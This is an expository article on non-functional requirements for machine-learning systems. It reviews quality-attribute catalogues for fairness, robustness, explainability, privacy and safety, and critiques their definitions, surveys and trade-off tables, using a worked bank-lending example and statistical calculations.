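# Non-functional requirements for machine-learning systems: catalogues of fairness, robustness, explainability, privacy and safety

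## What a non-functional requirement is and what changes when software learns

Software engineers divide a system's requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement states what the system must do, including the inputs it accepts, the results it returns and the actions it takes. A non-functional requirement states how well the system must do it, for example how fast, how securely or, when software makes decisions about people, how fairly. The property that a non-functional requirement constrains is called a quality attribute, and a catalogue is a structured list of quality attributes with definitions. Researchers and standards bodies have drawn up catalogues for conventional software since the 1970s. More recently, they and governments have drawn up catalogues for software that learns from data.

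Take a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, name loan approval, next to cancer detection, as a critical decision that learned software now influences. The bank's functional requirements might read:

- When an applicant submits a complete application, the system shall return approve, decline or refer to a loan officer.
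- The system shall store each result together with the data it used.
- The system shall send every declined applicant a letter giving the main reason.

Its non-functional requirements might read:

- The system shall return a result within two seconds for 99% of applications.
- The system shall not treat men and women differently without good reason.
- Nobody who sees the system's results shall be able to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

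A tester can check the two-second requirement with a stopwatch in an afternoon, but nobody can check the one about men and women, because the bank has not said what counts as different treatment or as a good reason for it. Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning and developed two main ways of handling it.

### Goal graphs and quality models

In *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*, Chung, Nixon and colleagues (2000) accept this vagueness and treat each non-functional requirement as a "softgoal", a goal that a design meets to a degree. A softgoal needs "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for finding a solution that is good enough, even if a better one exists.

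Their chapter *The NFR Framework in Action* works through a system for credit card accounts. The developer starts with two softgoals, secure accounts and good performance, and draws each as a cloud. The developer then breaks security down into integrity, confidentiality and availability, all of which the design needs, and breaks performance down into response time and storage space. Further down, the developer reaches things a programmer can build, such as an index on the account records or a signature check. Chung and colleagues call these operationalisations.

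The lines between the clouds are marked with a plus or a minus. Storing the data uncompressed speeds up responses but takes more space. Checking each access against eligibility rules protects confidentiality. It also protects accuracy by keeping out forgers, but it slows the system down. Asking customers for additional ID makes the system less friendly to use. The developer added user-friendliness to the graph only after consulting a catalogue of known conflicts.

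In the example, the developer then chooses to include the signature check and leave out the additional ID. The developer also includes the eligibility check, and records the reason that "Optimized validation will not hurt response time much." A labelling procedure carries the effects of these choices up the graph. Roughly, a plus link passes the lower goal's label upwards and a minus link inverts it. The developer stays in control throughout.

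This leaves a good record of why a design looks the way it does, but it does not test the design. "Will not hurt much" is a judgement, and another developer could label the same graph differently. The bank could put fair lending at the top of a graph, add "leave out the applicant's postcode" beneath it with a plus, and declare fairness satisficed without anyone counting refusals.

The other tradition is the quality model, a tree of characteristics and sub-characteristics for specifying and evaluating quality. The standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 9126 in 1991, with six top-level characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. In 2011 they replaced it with ISO/IEC 25010, which also has security and compatibility at the top level. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), has nine characteristics.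 Safety is new, usability has become "interaction capability" and portability has become "flexibility". Fairness, explainability and privacy are not among the nine. The international standard for AI quality, ISO/IEC 25059, belongs to the same family of standards.

A tree makes a good checklist because a team can go through its branches to see what it has forgotten. But it doesn't show where improving one quality harms another, and it sets no thresholds. ISO/IEC, for instance, define "time behaviour" as the capability to perform a function so that response time and throughput "meet the requirements", which leaves whoever writes the requirements to choose the numbers. That is reasonable for a standard meant to cover every kind of software product, but a bank that adopts the whole tree still has nothing to test until it sets its own thresholds.

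### The quarrel over the label

Both traditions assume that an engineer can tell a non-functional requirement from a functional one. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), the requirements researcher Martin Glinz compared thirteen sources, from IEEE standards to Wikipedia, and found no agreement on what the term means. Two of the thirteen did not define it.

His best example is one security requirement worded in three ways. A requirement that the system prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional by every definition he collected. It is still non-functional if it specifies that the probability of a successful intrusion must be below 10⁻⁵. Rewording it to require that the database grant access only to users with an authorised name and password makes it functional, even though the customer still wants the same thing.

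Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, collected the 346 requirements labelled "non-functional" or "quality" in 11 industrial specifications from five companies. They dropped 56 as out of scope or too vague to understand and split up the compound ones, which produced 530 requirements. By their count, 74.7% of these described how the system behaves. The rest concerned how it is represented or built, such as a requirement that it run on a particular platform. More than a fifth of the 530 were ordinary functions that had been mislabelled, and a tester could have written a normal system test for about half.

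These shares are less precise than the decimals suggest. In a pre-study, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers reworked their scheme, added a decision tree and eventually worked as a pair to classify every requirement, discussing each one. They also ran into Glinz's problem that the classification depends on wording: "shall authenticate the user" counts as externally visible behaviour, while "shall contain an authentication component" counts as internal structure. Both wordings still count as behaviour, so this mostly affects the share of requirements that could be tested from outside. The main finding would hold even if many requirements were reclassified.

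One of their smaller numbers matters more for machine learning. Of the 396 requirements that described behaviour, only 18 involved a probability.

Glinz had earlier proposed a classification without the words "functional" and "non-functional", but came to think this "too radical" because practitioners need some way to separate functional concerns from the others. He instead classifies a requirement by the concern behind it, regardless of its wording. The password rule therefore remains a security requirement, because its purpose is security. For those who want to keep the old term, he defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system".

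Most practitioners want to keep the distinction. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice*, surveyed 103 of them, recruited partly through personal contacts and mailing lists, so the percentages are rough. About 88% document quality requirements, and 85% of those separate them from functional ones. They like having the information in one place, and they point out that quality requirements shape the architecture and need different verification methods. Eckhardt and colleagues judge that many of the reasons rest on expectation rather than evidence. Some respondents reported that quality requirements get neglected or forgotten, and one said that test cases follow easily from functional requirements but that no method exists for deriving them from quality requirements. The label is convenient for sorting documents,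 but people may take it as permission not to test the quality requirements.

### When the behaviour comes from data

A conventional loan program contains rules that a person wrote, such as "decline if repayments would exceed 40% of income". To build a learned one, the bank feeds several years of loans and their outcomes to a training algorithm, which adjusts a model until its predictions fit those outcomes, without anyone writing the rule. The learned component is the part of the software whose behaviour comes from training, including the pipeline that prepares its data. An ML-enabled system (ML for machine learning) is the whole product that contains this component, along with its web form, database and letters.

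Data now determine the system's behaviour, as the program text used to, so a flaw in the data becomes a flaw in behaviour that can't be traced to any line of code. If the bank's records come from years in which loan officers kept turning down good applicants from one district, the model has few examples of people from that district repaying.

Correctness becomes statistical as well. If the hand-written program approves someone whose repayments would take 60% of income, it has a bug. But the model may approve someone who later defaults without having a bug, because some people with excellent records default. The bank can instead set a limit on the model's error rate over many applicants. This kind of requirement, which turned up 18 times in 396, becomes normal.

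A learned system also lacks a complete specification to test against. If the bank could write down exactly which applicants will repay, it would program that rule instead of training a model. It has only examples, which don't cover every case. Often a team cannot define the problem at the start. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022) point out in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* that a clear definition tends to emerge only after rounds of exploring the data. Requirements that engineers would once have fixed before building are therefore set late and keep changing.

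Finally, it is no longer obvious what a requirement is a requirement *on*. Habibullah and colleagues separate the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, the model's results and the wider system that acts on those results, and they sketch which properties apply to which part. The bank could place a demand on any of them:

- on the data, that they include enough applicants under 25;
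- on the algorithm, that it limit how far any single customer's record can shift the model;
- on the model, that it be simple enough for a loan officer to read;
- on the results, that refusal rates for men and women stay close together;
- on the system, that every borderline case go to a human being.

Meeting a requirement in one part of a system does not guarantee that it is met in another. A lending system can be unfair even if its model's results are perfectly balanced between men and women, if the loan officers who handle borderline cases approve men with less scrutiny than women.

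Five quality attributes cause most of the difficulty in learned systems, and the available definitions vary a lot in how much help they give. Habibullah and colleagues define fairness as the ability to operate "in a fair and unbiased manner", which is circular, and their list has no entry for robustness. Their definition of privacy is far sharper and already comes close to a test. The following will do as working definitions:

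- Fairness means that the system's decisions and errors do not fall more heavily on some people or groups than on others without justification.
- Robustness means that the system keeps working acceptably when its inputs differ from those it was trained on, whether by accident, through changing conditions or because someone tampered with them.
- Explainability is the extent to which a person can understand, in human terms, how the system works or why it gave a particular result.
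- Privacy means that someone who examines the system's results cannot tell whether a specific individual's information went into it.
- Safety means that the system does not bring about unacceptable harm under the conditions in which people use it.

### What makes a requirement checkable

None of these five sentences is something a tester can check. Glinz ties the form of a requirement to the way of verifying it: engineers can test or review a concrete operation, they can measure a quantity, and for a purely qualitative statement they have no direct verification, only indirect means such as prototypes or the judgement of the people concerned. To operationalise a quality attribute, in the sense that matters for measurement, is to turn it from a qualitative statement into a checkable requirement. (Chung and colleagues use the word for a technique that helps to achieve the quality, which is a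 different thing.)

A checkable requirement has four parts: a measure, a threshold, test conditions and a level of confidence. With all four in place, two people who test the same system should reach the same verdict. The bank's demand about men and women could become: *among customers who repaid their loans, the model's refusal rate for women shall exceed its rate for men by no more than 3 percentage points, on the loans the bank granted in the year before the model came in, with 95% confidence.*

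People tend to leave out the confidence level, and it can decide the outcome. Suppose that, when the bank runs those old loans through the model, it declines 12% of the women and 10% of the men. The gap is 2 points, under the limit. If the test covered 400 women and 400 men, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true gap is then 2 + 1.645 × 2.2, about 5.6 points, and the bank has not shown that it meets the requirement. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men the upper limit falls to about 2.7 points and the model passes. The gap is the same in both tests. A tester who simply compared 2 with 3 would have passed the model both times.

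The test conditions involve a decision too. The bank only knows whether the people it lent to repaid, so the test leaves out anyone it turned down that year. If the old process held women to a stricter standard, the women who got loans were unusually creditworthy, and the model will look fairer on them than it would on all applicants.

Someone has to choose the 3, because no calculation produces it, and someone has to choose the measure. Glinz observes that engineers broadly agree on measuring performance by time and volume, but not on how to measure any other attribute, so writing the requirement always involves getting the people concerned to settle how to measure it.

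Some measures also depend on human judgement, such as whether a refusal letter gives its reason clearly, so it matters how far the judges agree. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives Cohen's kappa as κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P₀ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers read the same 100 letters, each call half of them clear, and give the same verdict on 80, the expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

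## A catalogue built from interviews with practitioners

The circular definition of fairness and the much more precise definition of privacy come from the same list. A group at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg built it over six years, starting from a research agenda that Jennifer Horkoff published in 2019. In Habibullah and colleagues' summary, Horkoff argued that some of what engineers know about quality may not apply to machine-learning systems. In this account, explainability matters more, modularity (how cleanly a system divides into parts) matters less, the trade-offs change, and there was no unified collection of the relevant attributes. Horkoff proposed defining the new attributes and redefining the existing ones.

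### Ten interviews

Habibullah and colleagues began by interviewing ten people who build machine-learning systems, for about half an hour each, between December 2020 and February 2021. Six worked in Sweden and the others in Canada, Norway and Israel. Their fields included hospital decision support, cars and cybersecurity. The interviewers asked which quality attributes matter more or less when a system contains machine learning, which part of the system each attribute applies to, and how people measure it.

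Several interviewees did not know the term "non-functional requirement", so the interviewers showed them McCall's hierarchy, a quality model from the 1970s. Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the answers towards the attributes in that hierarchy.

Accuracy or correctness came up in eight of the ten interviews. Reliability, usability and testability came up in five each, explainability in four, safety and bias in three each, and fairness and privacy in two each. The counts are a weak guide to importance because they seem to include everyone who raised an attribute, including those who dismissed it. Usability has a count of five among both the important and the less important attributes. One interviewee cared less about usability because machine learning is "a more background component". Another, in a medical organisation, thought ethics needed less attention because people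 there already think about it all the time.

Practitioners also brought up retrainability, an attribute that conventional software lacks. A data scientist wanted requirements for when and how to retrain a model, and on which data. Some familiar attributes had taken on new meanings. The head of research at a cybersecurity firm pointed out that a team may discard its model when it gets a better one, so it has to maintain the pipeline that produces the models.

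All ten practitioners said they measure these attributes or need to. For accuracy, they named standard statistics such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. One described a clinical trial that compares doctors' judgement with and without the machine. For usability, they interviewed users or devised ad hoc metrics. A safety expert in the car industry traced each safety requirement to a test, but said of machine learning, "I am not aware of any possible measure yet".

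Habibullah and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are hard to measure, and report no measure for either. In a later paper, they say this is because such attributes are not easily quantifiable. That seems wrong for fairness, since a bank can easily count its refusals by sex. The bank still lacks agreement on which measure to use and what limit to set.

### Thirty-five definitions in seven groups

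In 2022 the group published definitions of 35 attributes, based on the authors' experience and a small sample of papers, websites, blogs and forums. In a series of meetings, the three authors then grouped attributes that served a similar purpose or that engineers could measure in a similar way. This produced six clusters and a seventh for leftovers. The last column below gives the number of publications that a Scopus database search found for each cluster, up to September 2021.

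| Cluster | Attributes | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correctness | accuracy, reliability, consistency, reproducibility, correctness, integrity, fault tolerance, repeatability | 105,805 |
| 2. Understanding decisions | interpretability, transparency, explainability, justifiability | 3,978 |
| 3. Ethics | bias, fairness, ethics | 5,538 |
| 4. Speed and resources | performance, efficiency, scalability | 140,695 |
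| 5. Fitting new settings | flexibility, domain adaptation, adaptability, interoperability, portability, reusability | 6,872 |
| 6. Protection | security, privacy, safety, trust | 33,343 |
| 7. Leftovers | complexity, usability, completeness, maintainability, traceability, testability | 19,207 |

Retrainability is missing from the table because the search found nothing for it. Completeness is treated as a leftover here, but elsewhere in the paper it belongs to the correctness cluster.

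Habibullah and colleagues call the clusters "a lightweight organizational structure", say they did not aim for a formal hierarchy, and accept that other people might sort the attributes differently. It would therefore be unfair to judge the clusters as a quality model. But they also suggest that developers use the clusters to find related attributes, so the placement matters. Cluster 6 groups safety with security and privacy. A team working on a driver-assistance system could read all of that cluster without finding accuracy, reliability or fault tolerance, where many of the system's dangerous failures would start. Robustness is missing from the list, and would fit partly in cluster 1 and partly in cluster 5.

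The definitions matter beyond Gothenburg because a later 30-item catalogue and a team at Carnegie Mellon University both drew on this work, but they vary in quality. Accuracy has a formula, correct predictions divided by all predictions. The entry for fairness is circular ("in a fair and unbiased manner") and gives a tester nothing to measure. The entry for bias doesn't help much, because it attributes bias to "erroneous assumptions in the ML process". A strict reader of that definition might conclude that a model has no bias even if the algorithm faithfully learned from the bank's records that good applicants from one district get turned down. The entry for consistency requires different raters who measure the same project to get similar results, so it describes the raters rather than the software.

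The catalogue defines explainability as how far people can explain a system's internal mechanics in human terms, and transparency as whether a user can infer why the system made a particular decision. By these definitions, a declined loan applicant needs transparency, and an engineer repairing the model needs explainability.

### Which part of the system an attribute applies to

Habibullah and colleagues also marked which of the five parts of a machine-learning system each of 19 of the attributes can apply to. All 19 apply to the whole system, 18 to the model, 17 to the algorithm, 12 to the results and 11 to the training data. They excluded only repeatability from the model, reasoning that the results vary but the model does not.

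They define flexibility in general as the ability of a system to react to changing demands or conditions. A flexible algorithm does this without significant re-implementation, a flexible model copes with new inputs and contexts without retraining, and a flexible system needs neither extensive re-implementation nor extensive retraining. They marked flexibility as not applicable to training data and results because they could not work out what it would mean for either.

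Suppose the bank starts lending to students. Its algorithm is flexible if the team can train it on student loans without rewriting it, and its model is flexible if it already gives sensible answers about students. The system could easily meet the first condition without meeting the second, so "the system shall be flexible" covers at least two requirements.

The table marks fairness as applying to all five parts and explainability as applying to all but the training data. That exception is doubtful, because an explanation that cites a code from the bank's old records will not help a customer if nobody at the bank remembers what the code stood for. Another cell conflicts with the paper's text, which states that "results can be reusable" although the table marks reusability as not applicable to results. The paper describes the whole table as an initial estimate based on experience and the sampled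 abstracts. The table is more useful as a prompt to ask about all five parts than as a set of answers.

Practitioners need the prompt mostly for data. Eight of the ten interviewees said they define these requirements over the model, four over the whole system and two over the data. In a later survey, 21 of 29 respondents chose the whole system, five the model and three the data. The shift from model to system may be due to the format, because interviewees could name several parts and each survey respondent apparently picked one. Few people in either group named the data, which is where the bank's trouble with the one district begins.

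### Three authors sort the papers

The search counts in the table of clusters are upper limits on the amount of relevant research. In machine learning "performance" often means accuracy, which inflates the count for cluster 4. Many other papers use machine learning to predict a quality of other software, such as its maintainability. To estimate how many papers were relevant, the three authors took about 20 attributes, mostly the less studied ones, and each read the titles and abstracts of 50 papers per attribute where the search had found that many. They voted independently on whether each paper was relevant, settled their disagreements in a meeting, and applied the relevant share to the full search count. They judged 44 of 50 papers on transparency relevant, and so estimated that 749 of the 851 found were relevant. The estimates are 980 of 1,089 for fairness and 621 of 706 for explainability,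 but only 42 of 277 for maintainability and 5 of 77 for testability.

Before the discussion, the raters measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. For a few attributes, they drew a second sample to see whether agreement would improve.

| Attribute | Relevant, first 50 | Kappa | Relevant, second 50 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 44 | 0.70 | | |
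| Fairness | 45 | 0.41 | | |
| Explainability | 44 | 0.22 | | |
| Ethics | 31 | −0.03 | | |
| Usability | 21 | 0.50 | 29 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 6 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Testability | 4 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.00 |

For ethics, three people who had worked on the definition together agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. They explain that for some attributes it is easy to tell a paper about building a better learned system from one that only uses machine learning to predict the attribute, but that they found this much harder for ethics and explainability.

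They add that high agreement comes more easily when few papers are relevant. This is true of plain agreement. If only 2 papers in 50 are relevant, most of the rest are probably obvious rejections, and three readers who rejected everything without looking would agree on all 50. But kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high in such a lopsided sample. Suppose the three agree on everything except one vote on one of the 2 relevant papers. Observed agreement is then 0.9867 and chance agreement 0.9356, so kappa is

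(0.9867 − 0.9356) / (1 − 0.9356) ≈ 0.79.

If half of the 50 papers had been relevant, the same stray vote would have left kappa at 0.97. The perfect score for testability therefore rests on very few votes. Another reason to discount it is that the search had found only 77 papers on testability, so two samples of 50 must share at least 23, which the researchers would already have discussed.

Kappa can also be low when nearly every paper is relevant, but that alone doesn't explain the 0.22 for explainability, because transparency also had 44 relevant papers out of 50 and reached 0.70. The authors seem to have had a less settled idea of what counts as explainability.

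These figures measure agreement about papers rather than systems. But if three co-authors who share a one-line definition cannot agree on whether an abstract concerns ethics in machine learning, two auditors using that definition will probably disagree on whether a product behaves ethically.

### Thirty people rate the attributes

The group then ran a survey to check the interviews against a larger sample. It was open from September 2021 to April 2022, and Habibullah and colleagues analysed up to 30 responses, half of them from Sweden. Twelve respondents worked in academia, ten in industry and eight in both. They rated 25 attributes from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), with these averages for some of them:

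| Attribute | Industry | Both | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.67 | 4.38 | 4.17 |
| Accuracy | 4.67 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| Safety | 3.89 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Privacy | 3.56 | 4.25 | 3.08 |
| Explainability | 3.33 | 4.13 | 3.33 |
| Transparency | 3.22 | 4.38 | 3.33 |
| Fairness | 3.11 | 4.38 | 3.67 |

People in industry rated fairness lowest of all 25 attributes. None of them called it very important, while people who work in both industry and research put it near the top. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the attention fairness gets in research may not have reached practice yet. They also point out that the respondents' fields could explain the result, since someone who works on cars may worry more about safety. The survey did not ask about fields.

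The sample is too small to decide between these explanations. The industry averages appear to come from nine people, one of whom rated fairness as not important. If that person had chosen "very important" instead, fairness would have had the same average as privacy. The respondents also saw the circular definition, so they may have been rating quite different things.

The answers about measurement are more uniform. Nineteen of 25 respondents agreed that missing baselines make these attributes hard to measure, and 22 of 26 agreed that measuring one requirement can depend on another elsewhere in the system. One respondent commented that accuracy on a test set guarantees nothing about a model in operation, where inputs may differ a lot from the test inputs.

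### From a list to a template

*A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) turns the catalogue into a five-step procedure. A team first selects and ranks the attributes that matter for its product, then defines them and decides which parts of the system they apply to. It then looks for trade-offs, chooses measures, and fills in a template for each requirement. The template has twelve fields, including the rationale, the measure, the target, any conflicting requirements and the person responsible.

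Their worked example requires a car's lane-detection model to detect lane divisions "on all road types with high accuracy". The measure is the F1 score, and the target is 99.99999%. The trade-off field records that the system blurs faces and number plates to protect privacy, which reduces accuracy.

This is much better than "fair and unbiased". The requirement has a measure and a threshold, but only a hint of test conditions and no confidence level. The target allows about one mistake for every 5 million lane markings the model detects correctly. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 15 million markings in a row without a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. The number is surely only an illustration, since the same paper's introduction gives 99.99% for a lane model. But nothing in the template would alert a team that it could hardly test the target it had set.

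The definitions did not improve. The definition of fairness is unchanged, and the definition of privacy is worse. It now depends on whether an observer can tell that "a specific information" was used in the computation, rather than a specific individual's information, as in the 2022 version.

In September and October 2023, Habibullah and colleagues presented the framework to five practitioners, three of them from the car industry. All five saw a need for something like it, and nobody wanted to remove a step. Three said that filling in the template for every requirement would take too long, and some asked for ready-made definitions, measures and targets. Because the practitioners were reacting to a presentation, their answers don't show whether the framework leads to better requirements. A team would have to use it on a real product to find out.

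Habibullah's doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), combines this work with group interviews of 19 people from five automotive companies. These practitioners often do not write complete requirements up front. They describe the conditions in which the car must operate and the scenarios it may encounter there. These descriptions partly supply the test conditions that the template lacks.

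The thesis develops a new measure for one attribute, maintainability. A standard way to judge how easily engineers can change a program is to count how many other parts each part depends on. Habibullah extended this count to include data files and trained models, and tested it on ten popular open-source projects. The average rose by 0.14%, which suggests that nearly all the dependencies the method can detect in these projects are still between pieces of code. A second measure, of how closely related the functions within a file are, rose by 3.41%. Habibullah leaves rigorous catalogues of definitions and measures for the other attributes to future work.

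## Catalogues compiled from the research literature, and the trade-offs they record

The interview-based clusters depend heavily on what ten practitioners mentioned and how three authors sorted it. Another way to build a catalogue is to collect every quality attribute covered in published research. De Martino and Palomba did this in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* for conventional machine learning and deep learning, excluding large language models and generative AI. The latest version of their review, dated February 2025, reports 31 non-functional requirements from 130 papers.

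### How the review found its papers

De Martino and Palomba first searched three databases for papers that contain both a term such as "machine learning" and the phrase "non-functional requirement" or its abbreviation. They left out words like "fairness" so that the list of requirements would come from the papers and not from earlier catalogues. Only 25 of the 3,054 hits met their criteria. Many researchers who work on fairness or robustness never call these non-functional requirements.

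The pair therefore went through about 57,000 papers published since 2012 in 13 conferences and nine journals, and picked out 111 more. They used these as starting points for "snowballing", which means checking the papers that each one cites and the papers that cite it. Four rounds added another 33. De Martino and Palomba then scored all 169 papers on three questions, such as how clearly each paper defines the requirement, and dropped 39. Only 11 of the remaining 130 came from their original search.

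The first author did most of the sorting. As a check, both authors judged the same 100 hits and agreed on 87% of them. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on all of another 50. They report no kappa, so chance may account for part of this agreement.

An earlier version, by De Martino and Palomba (2023), covered 69 papers and listed 30 requirements and more than 23 challenges. The later version covers nearly twice as many papers but adds only one requirement, traceability, for which they cite a single paper. The list is probably close to complete for this kind of research, but adding more papers from the same venues won't identify requirements that aren't discussed there.

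### Six classes of requirements

De Martino and Palomba sorted the requirements into six classes. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 130 papers cover each one.

| Class | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | accuracy (104) |
| Efficiency | performance (30), capacity (10), scalability (5), stability (3) |
| Maintainability | retrainability (12), transferability (10), reusability (6), replaceability (5), reproducibility (2), adaptability (1), traceability (1) |
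| Resiliency | robustness (65), security (33), "behavioral" (21), reliability (15), safety (14), privacy (9), flexibility (1), availability (1) |
| Sustainability | fairness (34), cost (12), energy consumption (10), accountability (5), ethics (1) |
| Usability | interpretability (20), explainability (15), transparency (8), imperceptibility (1) |

This makes 29 requirements, not 31. The separate list of paper counts has 33 names because it also includes efficiency, maintainability, sustainability and usability, which are also names of classes. The paper uses "behavioral" to mean how well a model's results match requirements and expectations.

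They present 12 attributes as missing from earlier work. Two of these, efficiency and adaptability, were already in the interview-based clusters, but energy consumption, transferability and accountability are new. Energy consumption covers training and running a model. Transferability is the degree to which a model trained on one data set works on another with similar characteristics. This would matter to a bank that takes over a competitor and wants to use its own model on the new customers. Accountability is the degree to which people or organisations are held responsible for what the model does. Software tests can't establish this because it depends on contracts, laws and who answers complaints.

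The grouping solves one problem of the interview-based clusters by putting safety next to robustness and reliability. However, it puts fairness under sustainability, with cost and energy consumption. De Martino and Palomba justify this by noting that reducing inequality is one of the United Nations' sustainable development goals. The argument is reasonable, but a bank's developers may not think to look under sustainability for a rule about refusing loans.

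The definitions are again uneven. Fairness means unbiased predictions and decisions "across different groups of individuals", so a tester at least knows to compare groups. Safety is the degree to which a model and its outcomes "are safe", which is circular. Stability is the degree to which a model's output varies when someone perturbs its input, so, read literally, a model whose output varies more is more stable. One definition of imperceptibility is producing output that nobody can tell from a human's, and another is fitting into a user's work without disrupting it. The only paper cited for imperceptibility also appears under attacks that manipulate a model's input. In that field, "imperceptible" usually describes a change too small for people to notice, so the term's original meaning may have been lost.

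De Martino and Palomba also compiled 26 challenges, with the causes and likely effects of each. For example, deep-learning models are hard to reproduce because training involves randomness and graphics processors do not always compute the same result. The most frequently reported challenge, found in 12 papers, is prioritising and balancing the requirements.

But the review offers little evidence about which requirements conflict. De Martino and Palomba suggest looking for requirements that researchers often study in the same domain, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and security in healthcare. However, the review counts only one or two healthcare papers for each of those four, and a paper can cover two requirements that don't conflict.

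### Why another review found eleven

Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025), in *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, reviewed 206 papers and identified 11 attributes: functional suitability, resource efficiency, system accuracy, usability, reliability, security, maintainability, portability, explainability, fairness and data quality. They based this list on 37 of the papers and used the others to study design decisions and their side effects.

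Those 37 papers contained 42 different names, compared with De Martino and Palomba's 33. Indykov and colleagues dropped the 18 names that appeared in fewer than five papers and merged the other 24 by meaning. Safety, robustness, scalability and trustworthiness became parts of reliability. Privacy went into security, ethics into fairness, and transparency and testability into maintainability. If De Martino and Palomba had applied the same cut-off, 21 of their names would have remained, and similar merging would leave roughly a dozen. The two totals differ mainly because Indykov and colleagues grouped the same qualities into broader categories.

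A short list is easier to use, but it can lead teams to overlook requirements. For example, a team could set a limit on downtime, tick off reliability and never write a requirement about injuries. Indykov and colleagues keep the merged names as sub-characteristics but record side effects only for the top-level attributes, so safety and privacy have no entries of their own.

The lists differ more substantially on data quality. Thirteen of the 37 papers name it, while De Martino and Palomba do not list it and define most of their attributes as properties of a model. Only the shorter list would prompt a bank to check whether its old records misrepresent one district.

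### What the counts can show

The two reviews also disagree about which attributes get the most attention. The table gives the share of papers that cover each one.

| Attribute | De Martino and Palomba (130 papers) | Indykov and colleagues (37 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 27% |
| Robustness | 50% | 35% |
| Fairness | 26% | 51% |
| Security | 25% | 49% |
| Explainability | 12% | 49% |
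| Safety | 11% | 51% |
| Privacy | 7% | 46% |

The search methods probably explain most of this. De Martino and Palomba took 54 of their papers from two large software engineering conferences, and they required a paper to concentrate on particular requirements. A researcher who proposes a way to make models more robust will normally report what it does to accuracy, and has no reason to mention privacy. Indykov and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "quality model", and wanted papers that contain lists of attributes. Anyone who draws up such a list will include fairness and safety, because it takes only a line to do so. (The 27% for accuracy is too low, since some of the 16 papers that name "performance" mean accuracy by it.)

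So a count can tell a team where it is likely to find methods to borrow, but it is a poor guide to what matters in a product. Indykov and colleagues assume that an attribute named in more independent papers applies to more systems, but not all the papers they count are independent. For instance, they count Horkoff's 2019 agenda separately from the interview-based catalogue that grew out of it.

A low count can also exclude an important quality. Compatibility, a top-level characteristic in the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, appeared in only two papers, so it fell below the cut-off. When the group presented its list at a Swedish meeting on requirements engineering, one of the six experts it consulted objected to the omission, but the method did not allow the group to restore compatibility. Retrainability was excluded for the same reason, although Indykov and colleagues accept that it can be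 very important for a system whose environment keeps changing.

### Tactics and their side effects

An architectural tactic is a design decision made to achieve a quality attribute. It is close to what Chung and colleagues call an operationalisation, such as the signature check in their credit card system. Indykov and colleagues identified 16 tactics for learned systems and looked for published evidence of how each affects ten of their attributes. They left out functional suitability because they found no common tactic for it.

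They found evidence for 85 of the 160 combinations and call these "potential quality trade-offs". The label is misleading because 53 of them are improvements, many of which are the purpose of the tactic. Another 22 are harms, and the evidence for the other ten is mixed.

One of the tactics is automated bias mitigation, a component that measures a model's decisions against sensitive attributes such as age or sex and tries to reduce unjustified differences. The bank might add it to make its loan decisions fairer. According to the studies that Indykov and colleagues collected, it would have these side effects:

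- Resource efficiency suffers, because detecting and correcting bias takes additional computation.
- System accuracy suffers, because the correction can distort or remove patterns that helped the model predict.
- The effect on reliability is mixed. The system may cope better with diverse data, but the correction can also change the model in ways nobody intended.
- The effect on data quality is mixed too.
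- Portability improves, because the system adapts more easily to new settings.

The search found no evidence either way on security, which includes privacy. But a bank that compares refusals by sex needs to know each applicant's sex, and has to protect that record. An empty cell in the table means only that the search found no evidence, so a team still has to consider the possible trade-off.

The filled cells also need careful reading, because one source is enough for a plus or a minus, and an effect counts as mixed once sources disagree. A clear plus may only mean that few people have studied the effect. For example, when Indykov and colleagues searched for ways to improve security, they found papers recommending federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. When they later searched for its trade-offs, they found papers describing how attackers can extract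 private data during training, and they changed its recorded effect on security to mixed.

The table also doesn't show how large each trade-off is. The bank might give up a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for fairer decisions but refuse to give up five points. Strong privacy protection during training can also weaken some of a model's abilities, and again the amount matters. Certain measures of fairness contradict each other mathematically, whatever engineering tactic a team picks. Indykov and colleagues checked the table only among themselves, and they recommend that practitioners test it.

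### Trade-offs at four companies

In *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, the same three researchers (Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber, 2025) interviewed six people at four Swedish firms that build, integrate or maintain AI systems for clients. The interviewees described 12 trade-offs. All four firms had to weigh resource efficiency against reliability, for example because simulations and stress tests take staff time and computing power. Three had to choose between accuracy and explainability.

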